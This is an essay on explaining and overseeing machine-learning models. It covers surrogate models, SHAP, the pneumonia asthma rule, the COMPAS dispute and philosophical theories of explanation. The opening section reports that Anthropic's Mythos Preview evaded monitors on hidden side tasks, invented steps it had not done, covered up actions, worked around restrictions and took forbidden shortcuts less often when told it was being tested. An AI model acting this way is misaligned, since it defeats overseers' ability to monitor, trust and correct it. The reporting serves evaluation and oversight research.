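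Weaker arguments can add up to a stronger conclusion if they fail in different circumstances. If four checks each miss a problem 30% of the time, all four will miss it only 0.8% of the time if they fail independently, but may miss it 30% of the time if they share a blind spot. One possible blind spot, which Anthropic lists among the limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

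### What a 24-hour review found and missed

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely as an agent, a system that takes actions on a computer. A small team ran about a dozen assessments in parallel, including an automated audit, attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour, and a replay of a week of real coding requests from staff. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead.

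The review found some early signs of trouble. The model was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without alerting a monitor, and it sometimes invented steps it had not carried out. But the most concerning behaviours emerged only later, when staff used the model under monitoring and early versions worked around restrictions to finish a task.

Anthropic gives several reasons. The automated auditor could not easily imitate very long sessions, and many of the worst behaviours were too rare to show up in a modest number of transcripts. Restricting access to a small group made the review safer but reduced the variety of situations it covered. The short deadline also led reviewers to focus on the most blatant failures.

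In later monitoring, Anthropic found clear cases of the model covering up its actions in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts, so even a much larger test could have missed this behavior. The review could still support the narrower claim that obvious failures were not common in the situations it covered.

### When the model recognises the test

A held-out test assumes that the model treats test cases like real ones. In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Anthropic found internal signs that Mythos Preview considered that it might be in a test. For the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, the company reported a stricter measure, the share of audit transcripts in which such awareness seemed to shape a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that this share was 43%, compared with 32% to 36% for three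 other recent models. The post objects that Anthropic offers little estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction.

A changed-input test can provide that estimate. In one small experiment, peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut, with and without an opening line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced the rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two 5.2 models are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the result matters for both. It comes from a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the effect is general, a summary based on recognisable tests would understate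 how often the model takes shortcuts in ordinary use, and more tests of the same type would only reinforce the error.

Developers can also intervene inside the model. During the 24-hour review, Anthropic ran a second version of the audit that suppressed Mythos Preview's internal representations of being tested. If the model behaves worse with them suppressed, the ordinary audit was too optimistic. Unchanged behaviour gives the audit some support, provided the suppression worked.

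### Who runs the test and who sets the pass mark

Outside testers reduce the risk that a developer is the only one evaluating its model, though their independence has limits. Before Mythos 5.2's release, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed how well the model could carry out AI research. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR based this judgement mainly on one task and on information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Other reviewers work only from documents, as in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which compares several developers' system cards for transparency and verifiability.

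In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 does not cross the company's next threshold for biological risk, but complains that nobody has said what score would have crossed it. The loan reviewer may likewise be tempted to accept the summary without having set a passing score, after seeing 190 correct predictions out of 200. If they had decided beforehand that the summary must predict at least 80% of refusals, the version that missed ten of the 20 refusals would have failed, despite being right about 95% of all decisions.

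## Using knowledge of the whole model to explain one decision

Once a summary of the whole model has passed its tests, people will want to use it to explain individual decisions. For example, when an applicant asks why the lender refused them, a reviewer might answer from the summary without examining that decision. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), a survey for practitioners, says, "If we can interpret a model globally, we can explain a single prediction." This is true of a complete model that people can read. It is less safe with a surrogate that usually agrees with the model, and an average over a population may reveal nothing about a given person.

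### Deriving a decision from the complete rule

Every decision of the loan model follows from its rule. The model judges existing customers by their repayment record, so it declines the application from the existing customer with a high income and a bad record. Philosophers of science call this pattern "explanation by general laws." The rule also shows that the model would have approved the application if the customer had had a good record or been a new customer, and that a low income would have made no difference.

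Some larger models are readable in a similar way. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used models that add up a separate score for each feature and for a few pairs of features:

log odds of the outcome = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, and each fⱼ can be plotted as a curve and each fⱼₖ as a heat map. A patient's score for a feature is the height of that feature's curve at the patient's value. The model calculates its prediction from these scores, so nobody has to estimate them.

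One of the models predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. It gave one patient a probability of 93%, when the base rate was about 9%. The four largest scores came from the patient's history of hospital stays, including 40 stays in total and 19 in the past year. The six largest scores added up to about 1.5, but the rise from 9% to 93% is an increase of almost 5 in the log odds. The top six of the model's 4,456 terms therefore account for less than a third of the increase, and the rest can be found further down the list. A short explanation can leave out most of the reasons for a decision even when the whole model is known. For some types of model, it is also computationally hard to find the smallest set of inputs sufficient to determine one decision.

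### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived, so guessing gives 0.5.

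The project also tried a less accurate method that produces readable rules. One of these rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that when the researchers asked the doctors, who consider asthma a serious risk factor, the doctors thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) added in a talk that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. The models had learned the effect of the treatment, so a hospital that used their predictions to decide whom to admit might have sent these patients home.

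The project used logistic regression instead of the neural networks. The regression model had learned the same pattern, but changing one weight was enough to correct it. The researchers could have repaired the networks too, for instance by retraining them without asthma patients, but they worried that they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk without anyone knowing.

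Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable additive model on 9,847 pneumonia patients, and the asthma pattern appeared again. The model also gave lower risk scores to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Nobody on the original project had noticed these two patterns, which Caruana and colleagues suspect have a similar cause. An expert can delete the term behind such a pattern, or redraw its curve, without changing the rest of the model.

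Someone who reviewed patients one at a time could easily have missed the asthma rule. A list of the factors that most raised a patient's risk, like the one for the readmission patient, would leave out asthma because it lowered the score. Files from patients without asthma would have given little hint of the problem. Testing the model on held-out patients would not have exposed it either, because they had received the same kind of care. A faithful explanation of one asthma patient's score could have revealed the rule, but only if it included factors that lower risk and the reader knew enough medicine to object. In the readable model, asthma is one of 56 terms and has its own graph, so anyone who goes through all the terms will see it.

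The model still couldn't explain why asthma patients survived more often. That took doctors who knew how hospitals treated them.

### What readable models can do

On tabular data, readable models can be as accurate as unreadable ones. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.849 and 0.846 for two less readable methods. For hospital readmission, with almost 4,000 features per patient, the readable model and the best alternative both had an AUC of 0.783.

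Rudin, Wang and Coker report in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020) that the same is true of predicting whether people will reoffend, and that a judge could memorise some of the readable models. In a follow-up, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), they give the example of a model that predicts an arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three.

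These comparisons are several years old, and they use features that mean something to people, such as age or blood pressure. A single pixel or word fragment means much less, and developers cannot write out a large language model as a set of curves. People who oversee such a model have to explain its decisions from an incomplete description of its rule.

### Surrogates that are usually right

A surrogate that agrees with its model on 95% of decisions can still be wrong on half of the refused applicants, who are the people most likely to ask for an explanation. This happens if the model refuses 10% of applicants and all of the surrogate's errors are on refusals, as in the held-out test with ten missed refusals.

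If a surrogate's overall error rate is e and a group makes up a share s of the population, the error rate within the group can be as high as e/s, capped at 100%. With an overall error rate of 5%, the surrogate could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 5% or less of applicants. By the definitions from Fossemò and colleagues, a surrogate can therefore be a good global explanation and still a poor local one for a particular applicant.

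The reviewer can at least check what the surrogate predicts for the applicant. If it predicts approval for someone the model refused, it cannot explain the refusal. Even if it predicts the refusal, it may give the wrong reason. The mistaken rule "approve if income is high" predicts 75% of the loan model's decisions but gives the right reason for only 50%, those about new customers. If the reviewer tells the existing customer with a low income and a bad record to earn more, and they do, the model will still decline them.

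### Averages and the ecological fallacy

Income and repayment record tie for the most important feature in the loan model, each with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.25. If we know nothing about an applicant, there is a 50% chance that changing their income would reverse the decision, but that chance falls to zero once we learn that they are an existing customer.

A closely related mistake is to draw conclusions about individuals from figures about groups, which statisticians call the "ecological fallacy". Suppose the lender has two branches that serve only existing customers. At the first, 80% of customers have a high income and 80% have a good repayment record. At the second, both figures are 20%. The model approves 80% of applicants at the first branch and 20% at the second, so the branch with more high-income customers has the higher approval rate. Someone who saw only the branch figures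 might conclude that a high income had helped these customers, but the model didn't use income in any of these decisions.

A feature's mean absolute SHAP value limits how many applicants the feature can affect strongly. Absolute values are never negative, so if their mean is m, at most a share m/t of applicants can have a value of t or more. With a mean of 0.01, at most 10% of applicants can have a value of 0.1 or more, though the mean doesn't identify which applicants they are.

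### The dispute over COMPAS

Sometimes outsiders have only a model's outputs and must infer both its general rule and the reasons for individual decisions. One example is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe (now equivant), has treated the formula as a trade secret.

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), by the news organisation ProPublica, studied scores from Broward County, Florida. It found that among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. This comparison requires no assumptions about the formula.

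The other main finding came from a regression that fitted weights for race, age, sex, prior offences, type of charge and later reoffending to the scores of 6,172 defendants. ProPublica reported that, after adjusting for the other factors, black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. Its main article described the regression as a test that "isolated the effect of race".

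The regression is a surrogate for COMPAS, and the 45% difference applies to only one kind of defendant: a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and does not reoffend. Under the published weights, his chance of a medium or high score is 18% if he is white and 26% if he is black. For a man under 25 with the same type of charge and five prior offences who does reoffend, the chance is 86% if he is white and 91% if he is black, a relative difference of only 6%.

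Rudin and colleagues dispute the conclusion about race drawn from the regression, and their argument starts with age. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives a formula in which each extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount. At most ages, the data seemed to include people with no earlier criminal history, who should have the lowest possible score for their age. If the formula were correct, these lowest scores would form a straight line when plotted against age. Instead they formed a curve that fell by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33 but only 0.021 a year after 50.

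The curve matters because ProPublica had sorted defendants into three age bands, and race and age are correlated in the data, so the weight on race could partly reflect the crude treatment of age. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from the general risk scores and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. For one method, adding race reduced the typical error only from 0.533 to 0.524. They hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. They also point out that an accurate imitation of COMPAS that uses race doesn't prove that COMPAS uses it, because an imitation without race can be almost as accurate.

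ProPublica had already defended its regression against the company's criticism. Its *Technical Response to Northpointe* says the aim was to find out whether race was related to high scores after controlling for other factors, and that black defendants tend to get higher scores than white defendants with similar characteristics. Rudin and colleagues also found a large weight on race when they repeated the regression. Their criticism is stronger against the claim that the formula responds to race itself than against the claim that similar defendants get different scores, although the size of the gap between "similar" defendants also depends on how closely one matches them by age.

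Rudin and colleagues reconstructed COMPAS without data on the 22 questionnaire items about work, education and substance abuse, and they couldn't explain much of the score that remained after subtracting age. Their point about imitations also applies to their own, because a good imitation that doesn't use race doesn't prove that COMPAS ignores features that stand in for race.

Northpointe replied that its guide was an informal description and that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. In their first article, Rudin and colleagues had described the link between scores and criminal history as weak. When they repeated part of the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer link.

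Neither analysis lets a defendant check their score. Rudin and colleagues found a person with 22 arrests and 40 charges whom COMPAS had placed in the lowest of ten categories for violent risk. Someone may have entered the wrong data, or the formula may give little weight to that history. Anyone with the formula and the inputs could recalculate the score and find out which. Northpointe says the agencies using COMPAS have this information, but in the Wisconsin case that Rudin and colleagues cite, the report on a defendant only had to include a statement that the method was proprietary.

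### Regions where the model behaves the same way

A regional explanation describes how a model behaves in one area of its input space. *VINE* (2019) treats these explanations as exceptions to a general pattern, which applies unless a case falls into a particular region. If a model behaves uniformly within a region, a conclusion about the region also holds for each case in it. The loan model has two such regions, new customers and existing customers.

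Reviewers of real models have to find the regions first. *Regional Explanations*, by Salim Amoukou and Nicolas Brunel, presents a method called R-LOCO that needs only a table of inputs and outputs:

1. Train a model to predict the outputs from all the features, and one further model for each feature that leaves that feature out.
2. For every case, measure how much worse the prediction gets without each feature.
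3. Group cases for which the same features matter to a similar degree.
4. Place a new case in the group whose members have the most similar inputs, and give it that group's average scores.

In the loan example, approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0. Without income, the best prediction for any new customer is 1/2, which gives a squared error of 1/4. For an existing customer, leaving out income adds no error. Leaving out repayment record adds 1/4 for existing customers and nothing for new ones, and leaving out customer status adds 1/4 for half the applicants in each group. The two tightest groups are therefore new and existing customers. For existing customers, R-LOCO gives income a score of zero, whereas their SHAP values for income are 0.125 or −0.125.

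Amoukou and Brunel tested R-LOCO on a similar model, which adds up one pair of features or another depending on a switch. Leaving out the switch, they checked whether each method ranked the two features in use as its top two. R-LOCO found 97% of the features in use, compared with 53% for LIME and 41% for SHAP. On a more complex model with two switches, R-LOCO found only 67%, although it reached 94% when the researchers supplied the correct regions. These models suited R-LOCO because they consisted of separate regions. On two real datasets, it mostly did better than the alternatives at identifying features whose removal hurt predictions.

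The method can also fail to separate inputs that the model treats differently. Suppose a model outputs X₂ when X₁ is positive and −X₂ when it is negative. Leaving out either feature causes the same squared error on both sides, so R-LOCO cannot separate the two sides unless it also records the direction of the error. Correlated features cause a different problem. If an applicant's district carries almost the same information as their income, leaving out either one barely increases the error, so both can get low scores even though the model relies on income. If scores vary widely within a group, the group's average is a poor guide to any one member. A reviewer can check for this variation, but the check would not reveal either of the two problems above.

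*GRANITE* (2026) instead looks for regions where different explanation methods agree, and recalculates each explanation using reference data from that region. In the loan example, this would favour the same division, because only one feature matters within each group. But even within a region, agreement between methods is weak evidence that their explanations are accurate.

Developers can also choose the regions before training. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) describes how to train a neural network to behave simply within each of several human-intuitive regions picked by experts. A lender could require simple behaviour for new customers and for existing ones, and tell each applicant which region's rule applies to them. The lender would still need to test each rule on held-out decisions from its region, because training encourages simple behaviour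 but doesn't guarantee it.

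## What counts as understanding a model rather than explaining its decisions

Anyone who can derive every decision of the loan model from its rule seems to understand the model, but someone who only has correct explanations of many individual decisions may not. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what makes something an explanation, and more recently about whether understanding a subject is more than having many explanations. Their theories differ on how much general knowledge it takes to explain a single case.

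### Laws, patterns and manipulation

The modern debate began with Carl Hempel. In his account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, explaining an event means deducing it from true premises, including at least one law that the deduction needs. For example, the loan model's refusal of an existing customer with a bad repayment record follows from the premises that the model declines existing customers with bad records and that this applicant is one of them. The refusal doesn't follow without the general premise, so explaining even one decision requires a statement about many.

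A generalisation can be true without explaining the cases it covers. Hempel contrasts the law that gases expand when heated under constant pressure with the claim that every member of a certain school board in 1964 was bald. Even if true, the claim about the board doesn't explain why any member was bald. A summary of past decisions can be true by accident in the same way. Suppose every existing customer with a high income who applied last year also had a good repayment record. "The model approves existing customers with high incomes" would then fit all of last year's decisions without explaining them, and it would fail for the first such customer with a bad repayment record.

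Michael Scriven objected that people can explain events without citing a law. For example, it seems enough to say that an inkwell tipped over because a knee hit the desk. Hempel replied that anyone who says the knock caused the spill is tacitly claiming that some regularity links such knocks to such spills. Most explanations of AI decisions resemble Scriven's example. "The model declined you because your income was low" can be true of a new customer, but on Hempel's view it implies a generalisation whose scope nobody has stated. The reviewer with four files from new customers guessed the scope and was wrong. Scriven still has a point, because a reviewer can confirm that income made the difference by raising it and running the model again, without knowing any rule. However, this test only shows the reviewer that some rule connects income to this decision, not what the rule is.

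Hempel also accepted explanations based on statistical laws, provided the laws make the event probable. Taking penicillin can explain someone's recovery from an infection if most people who take it recover. But if a language model gives a harmful answer to some prompt once in 10,000 samples, a correct statistical law about that prompt makes the answer improbable, so by this standard it cannot explain the answer. The explanation would have to include the random numbers that the program drew while sampling.

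Philip Kitcher argues that explanation is unification. Scientists explain by deriving many facts from a few patterns of argument, and so "reduce the number of facts we have to accept as ultimate". The loan rule lets us derive all eight decisions from one pattern, which is to look up the customer's status and then check the feature that goes with it. A list of the eight rows leaves us with eight separate facts. Kitcher also requires patterns to be stringent, meaning that they restrict which arguments count as instances. "The model decided on the basis of the application" covers every decision but isn't stringent, because it would cover the opposite decisions equally well.

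Unification describes well what a summary does for its reader, but it can't settle how a model works. A program that applies the loan rule and one that looks up stored decisions have the same outputs, so the most unified description of those outputs is the same for both, even though it matches only the first program's procedure. Critics of Kitcher raise a related problem about physics. Astronomers can use Newton's laws to derive the planets' present motions from their future ones as simply as they can derive the future ones from the present, yet we think only the earlier motions explain the later ones.

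*Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao 2021) applies James Woodward's account of causation to AI. On this account, X causes Y if manipulating X changes Y or the probabilities of its values. A causal relationship is more stable if it continues to hold under more changes in background conditions. In the loan model, changing a new customer's income reverses the decision whatever their repayment record, but changing an existing customer's income has no effect. The relationship therefore holds in two of the four combinations of record and status.

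Stability comes in degrees, so on this account there is no sharp line between explaining a decision and explaining a model. An explanation is more general when the relationship it describes holds under more changes. This account also fits the practice of testing a summary on altered inputs. But explaining one decision doesn't show how stable the relationship is, so a reviewer has to change other things as well to find out.

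### Whether many explanations add up to understanding

Knowledge can come in isolated pieces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out that a person can know it is raining just by opening their eyes, while knowing little else about rain. Understanding usually involves connections. Philosophers distinguish explanatory understanding, or understanding why something happened, from objectual understanding, or understanding a subject such as quantum mechanics. According to Jonathan Kvanvig, understanding a subject means grasping the explanatory and conceptual connections among many pieces of information.

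Kvanvig argued that objectual understanding can't be reduced to explanatory concepts. Khalifa (2013), in *Is understanding explanatory or objectual?*, replies that Kvanvig fails to establish this and proposes a framework for reducing it. A parallel dispute concerns single events. On the traditional view, someone who knows that an eclipse occurred and comes to understand why has only gained more knowledge, of the eclipse's causes. Grimm examines objections to this view in *Understanding as knowledge of causes*.

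The loan model is small enough to test the reduction. Suppose a reader receives a correct explanation for each of the eight kinds of applicant, and each explanation lists every single change that would reverse the decision. The reader can now predict everything the model does. But they also need to know that there are only eight kinds of applicant, and none of the explanations includes that fact. They may also have missed that customer status determines which other feature counts. A reader who knew this rule would notice a mistyped row in the list, while one who only looked up answers would repeat the error. For a model with many features, the list would be too long to use without finding a pattern.

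Someone who thinks understanding a subject reduces to explanatory understanding can reasonably reply that "Why does income matter for new customers but not for existing ones?" also asks for an explanation, which the rule supplies. Understanding the model might then consist of being able to answer enough such questions. Hempel, too, meant his account to cover regularities as well as single events. But the question about income concerns a general fact rather than a single decision. Even if understanding a subject reduces to explanatory understanding, it doesn't follow that understanding a model reduces to explanations of its decisions. Yao makes a similar point about levels. When we want to explain which rules a model follows, switching to an account of the process behind a particular output won't necessarily improve the explanation, just as explaining a program doesn't require tracking electrons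 through a processor.

Philosophers also disagree about whether understanding means grasping how one's beliefs cohere or how things in the world depend on one another. The reviewer's mistake counts against relying on coherence alone. The four explanations were consistent with each other and with the conclusion that income determines the model's decisions, so the reviewer could not tell from their coherence that half of the customers were missing. Similarly, Hempel distrusted the feeling of understanding because a poor explanation can also satisfy a questioner.

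### Whether complexity can make a network unexplainable

Erasmus and colleagues argue that neural networks are explainable however large they become. They say that whether something is an explanation depends on the relation between its premises and the thing explained. If that relation is deduction, adding premises makes the deduction longer, but it is still a deduction. They apply this to an 18-layer network that classifies the density of breast tissue in mammograms. Its weights, its architecture and the numbers that encode an image together entail its output. Listing them all therefore explains the output in Hempel's sense, even if no radiologist could follow the list.

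On this view, complexity can make an explanation harder to understand, and how well it is understood also depends on the person. Erasmus and colleagues use "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into another that someone can understand more easily. An interpreter can keep the same output and find simpler premises, restrict the explanation to fewer cases, or replace the network with a function that approximates it. A local explanation of the network's output for one mammogram is then an interpretation of the full explanation, which is unreadable.

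Páez argues in *Axe the X in XAI* that the thesis that every output has an explanation is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" means whatever produced the output, known or unknown. If it means a true description that someone could give, Páez argues that one is often unavailable, for two main reasons. Many settings of a network's parameters can perform equally well, so nobody can verify which setting produced the output. And a list of parameter values is a collection of particular facts, whereas Hempel insisted that laws be general.

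The argument about verification is weak when the developer holds the model. Data alone may not single out one set of parameters, but the developer can read them from a file instead of inferring them. The argument has more force for outsiders, such as the researchers who tried to reconstruct COMPAS from its scores. The argument about laws is stronger, but also incomplete. Each weight is a particular fact, but unlike a list of past decisions, the weights and architecture together determine an output for every possible input, including inputs nobody has submitted.

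Páez also objects that Erasmus and colleagues can't describe a network as a causal mechanism, because its operations are mathematical and only the hardware is physical. That is a problem for theories that require causes to transmit energy or some other physical quantity. It is much less of a problem for Woodward's counterfactual theory, which requires only that changing an internal feature changes the output, as happened when researchers replaced features for Texas with features for California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. Páez agrees that a counterfactual theory would suit networks better.

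Erasmus and colleagues are probably right that complexity alone doesn't make a network unexplainable, but this helps an overseer very little, because the explanation they guarantee is one nobody can read. The practical difficulty lies in interpreting that explanation and knowing whether the readable version still supports the conclusion someone wants to draw.

### Understanding as the ability to use a model

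Páez would rather aim for understanding than keep searching for a definition of explanation. A person who understands a system can tell what would happen if things were different, and can use, repair or improve the system. Understanding can therefore be tested without guessing what is in someone's head. In an example Páez borrows from the philosopher Henk de Regt, a student may correctly answer that carbon dioxide causes global warming, but doesn't understand the warming until they grasp how the greenhouse effect connects the two.

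Páez argues for surrogates of the whole model, such as short decision trees, over explanations of single outputs. A tree shows how features combine, and a reader can follow its other branches to see what would have changed the result. An applicant can learn from a counterfactual explanation how to get a different output, but not why the change works. Páez adds that counterfactual explanations are unstable, depend on an arbitrary measure of closeness, and did little in user studies to help people predict a system's behavior.

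Páez's deepest objection is that most counterfactual methods change one feature and hold the rest fixed, although in real life the features affect each other. For instance, an applicant who takes a second job to raise their income may miss payments on other debts. This is a serious objection to using counterfactuals as advice, but not to using them as evidence about the model, which computes its output from whatever values someone enters. A decision tree has the same limitation, since a reader who follows another branch also changes one feature and holds the others fixed.

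A surrogate always misrepresents the original model in some respect, because otherwise it would be the same model. Páez accepts this and requires only that the surrogate be "true enough", a phrase from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. In *An Anatomy of Understanding*, Elgin (2023) argues that scientists use models, idealisations and distortions to understand their subjects, so their understanding can't consist only of true beliefs.

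Defining understanding as an ability leaves open which abilities to test, and success depends on the task. The rule "approve if income is high" lets the reviewer predict every decision about new customers and three-quarters of all decisions. By Páez's standard the reviewer understands the model to some degree, which seems fair. But by the same standard, a person would count as understanding the model well if their surrogate got 95% of decisions right and half of the refusals wrong, and nobody tested them on refusals.

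### Whether safety needs an account of the mechanism

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, think that most explainability research follows a divide-and-conquer strategy. Researchers match one method to one audience and one question, and obtain separate pieces of information that nobody joins together. Kästner and Crook argue against relying on this strategy because a safe system must behave acceptably on inputs it has never encountered, and testers can't try them all. They think that knowledge of a system's functional organisation, meaning which parts do what and how they work together, carries over to new inputs in a way that separate explanations do not.

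They distinguish this "holistic" knowledge from what the field calls global explanation. A partial dependence plot, for example, shows how a model's average output varies with one feature. It covers the whole model but can fail to show how the model works. In the loan example, the plot for customer status is flat because the model approves half of new customers and half of existing ones. A reader would conclude that status has no effect, even though it determines which rule the model applies.

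Kästner and Crook's main example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label shows that it influenced the result but not why CLIP relied on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the error easy to explain and to predict for other labels. Kästner and Crook propose studying networks as biologists study organisms, by splitting a function into parts, locating the parts, and rebuilding them. In one case, researchers rebuilt a curve-detecting circuit by setting its weights by hand, and it responded much like the original.

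Kästner and Crook reply to several objections. They say a model with billions of parameters may still be manageable because the same patterns recur in it. Developers release new models faster than anyone can study them, but findings about one model may transfer to the next. Kästner and Crook concede that no such account will predict every effect of a model in society, and they see the other methods as complementary.

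Their premise that separate explanations don't generalise is not always true. The loan reviewer could work out how the model treated existing customers from exact SHAP values for new ones, because the reviewer knew that the model had only eight possible inputs, all equally likely. The premise is far more plausible for large networks, where no one can assume so much. CLIP also supports a slightly different conclusion from theirs. Anyone who thought of sticking a label on an apple could have found the fault without looking inside the model. Knowing about the neurons is valuable because it tells a tester which of countless possible inputs to try, but the tester still has to try them.

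A partial account of the mechanism also can't rule out that some unexamined part determines the output on unusual inputs. To conclude that a system is safe, an overseer would need to know that the account covers every part of the mechanism that matters for safety. This is as hard to establish as any other claim that a model never does something.

Others doubt that safety requires such an account. According to Knoks and Raleigh, in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, the philosophers Durán and Jongsma hold that doctors may trust a medical AI system that comes from a reliable process. Signs of reliability include verification, tests under varied conditions, a record of past use and expert knowledge. Knoks and Raleigh agree that a good record is sometimes enough. Relying on a record is safer when every input is a standardised scan of the same organ than when inputs vary widely. Kästner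 and Crook's argument is therefore strongest for systems that receive open-ended inputs, such as general-purpose language models. The mechanisms of these systems are also the hardest to describe.

### When a simplification is harmless

Critics say LIME and similar methods produce rationalisations. The simple model these methods use to explain a network calculates something different from the network and sometimes gives a different output, so it may create only what some critics call "ersatz understanding". The philosopher Fleisher, whose view Knoks and Raleigh summarise, accepts that the simple models are inaccurate but denies that this disqualifies them. Scientific models are often highly idealised too, and people still learn from them. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as if they did not attract one another, but it still helps students understand why a heated gas in a sealed container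 pushes harder on the walls. If LIME captures part of what drives a network's output, its inaccuracy is not an objection in principle.

Knoks and Raleigh lean towards Fleisher's side but see an important difference between the gas law and a simplified model of a network. Physicists know what they left out of the gas law, so they have a reasonable idea of when it will matter, but people who simplify a network don't know how it transforms its input, so they can't tell what the simplification omits. Durán more harshly compares the simple model to Ptolemy's model of the planets, which accounted for their apparent backward motion but gave no genuine understanding of why they seem to move that way. Durán wants proponents to spell out the formal connection between the simple model and the network before anyone treats the model as an explanation of the network.

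A simple model of a network is easier to test than one of a planet or an economy, because anyone with access to the network can run it on as many inputs as they like and measure how often the two disagree. These tests show how large the error is on the inputs tried, but not what causes it or where a rare and serious error might be.

How much an error matters depends on the question. Let f be the model, g a simplified version of it, and Q(f) and Q(g) the answers that each gives to a numerical question Q, such as the approval rate. The simplification is harmless for that question if

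|Q(f) − Q(g)| ≤ t

for every population in which people will rely on the answer, where t is the largest error they can accept. For a yes-or-no question, the two answers have to match. The rule "approve if income is high" is harmless for some questions about the loan model and misleading for others.

| Question | Answer from the income rule | Answer from the model |
|---|---|---|
| What share of applicants gets approved? | 50% | 50% |
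| Would a higher income help a declined new customer? | Yes | Yes |
| Would a higher income help a declined existing customer with a low income? | Yes | No |
| Do repayment records ever matter? | No | Yes |

Even the correct answers depend on the population. Suppose a recession reduces the share of existing customers with good records from 50% to 20%, while incomes stay the same. The model then approves 35% of applicants, but the income rule still predicts 50%. Someone using the rule to forecast approvals could not have foreseen this error from the rule's past accuracy.

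Readers also need to know which parts of a simplification are false. A physicist who sees the attraction between molecules set to zero knows that the real value is small but not zero. An applicant who sees that LIME gave a feature no weight can't tell whether the model ignores it, whether its effect is small, or whether it would matter only after a larger change than LIME tried. The same zero could reassure a developer looking for the main influences on a decision but mislead a regulator checking that the model never uses ethnicity.

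### The link between the model and the world

Emily Sullivan asks whether a network can help people understand the phenomenon it makes predictions about. According to Knoks and Raleigh, Sullivan thinks the obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's complexity or opacity. Sullivan compares networks with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people move house because of preferences about their neighbours. That model shows how segregation could arise, but it helps explain actual segregation only because there is some evidence that people do move for such reasons.

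Sullivan thinks that a network that detects melanoma can improve our understanding of how to classify moles, but that we can't learn how sexual orientation relates to appearance from a network that predicts it from photographs of faces. Both networks are opaque, but there is better evidence for the link that the melanoma network relies on. Doctors already had reasons to think that a mole's appearance indicates disease, while the face classifier might be picking up grooming or camera angles.

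Knoks and Raleigh's account suggests a reply to Sullivan. Schelling labelled the parts of his model when he built it, so researchers know which claims about people to check. With a neural network, researchers can't gather evidence about whether the internal parts correspond to anything real until someone identifies what those parts represent. On this account, opacity matters because it stops researchers from reducing link uncertainty. Sullivan's argument holds up best where evidence from outside the network already supports the link, as with moles.

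Reading a whole model doesn't establish the link either. Anyone could see the asthma term in the readable pneumonia model, but it took doctors to explain the pattern behind it. Similarly, a reviewer who knows the loan model's whole rule can explain every approval and refusal, but still has no evidence that existing customers with good repayment records will pay back their next loan.

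## Deciding whether an overseer understands enough

Few overseers need to understand everything about a model. An applicant challenging a loan refusal needs to know different things from an official deciding whether a lender may start using the model. Whether someone understands enough depends on whether they have evidence for the claims their task requires them to make.

### What five overseers need to know

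| Role | Claims they must be able to make | Evidence for the claims | When tested behaviour is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person affected | "The lender had the right data about me" and "this change would have reversed the decision" | The recorded data, and a rerun of the model on corrected or changed data | Usually, because a rerun shows whether a correction matters |
| Reviewer of single decisions | "I should accept this decision" or "I should reverse it" | A checked explanation, facts missing from the application, and error rates for similar cases | When the case resembles many others with known outcomes |
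| Validator | "This summary predicts the model's decisions for this population, with this error rate" | Random held-out decisions, changed inputs and searches for counterexamples | For claims about how often something happens, but rarely for "never" |
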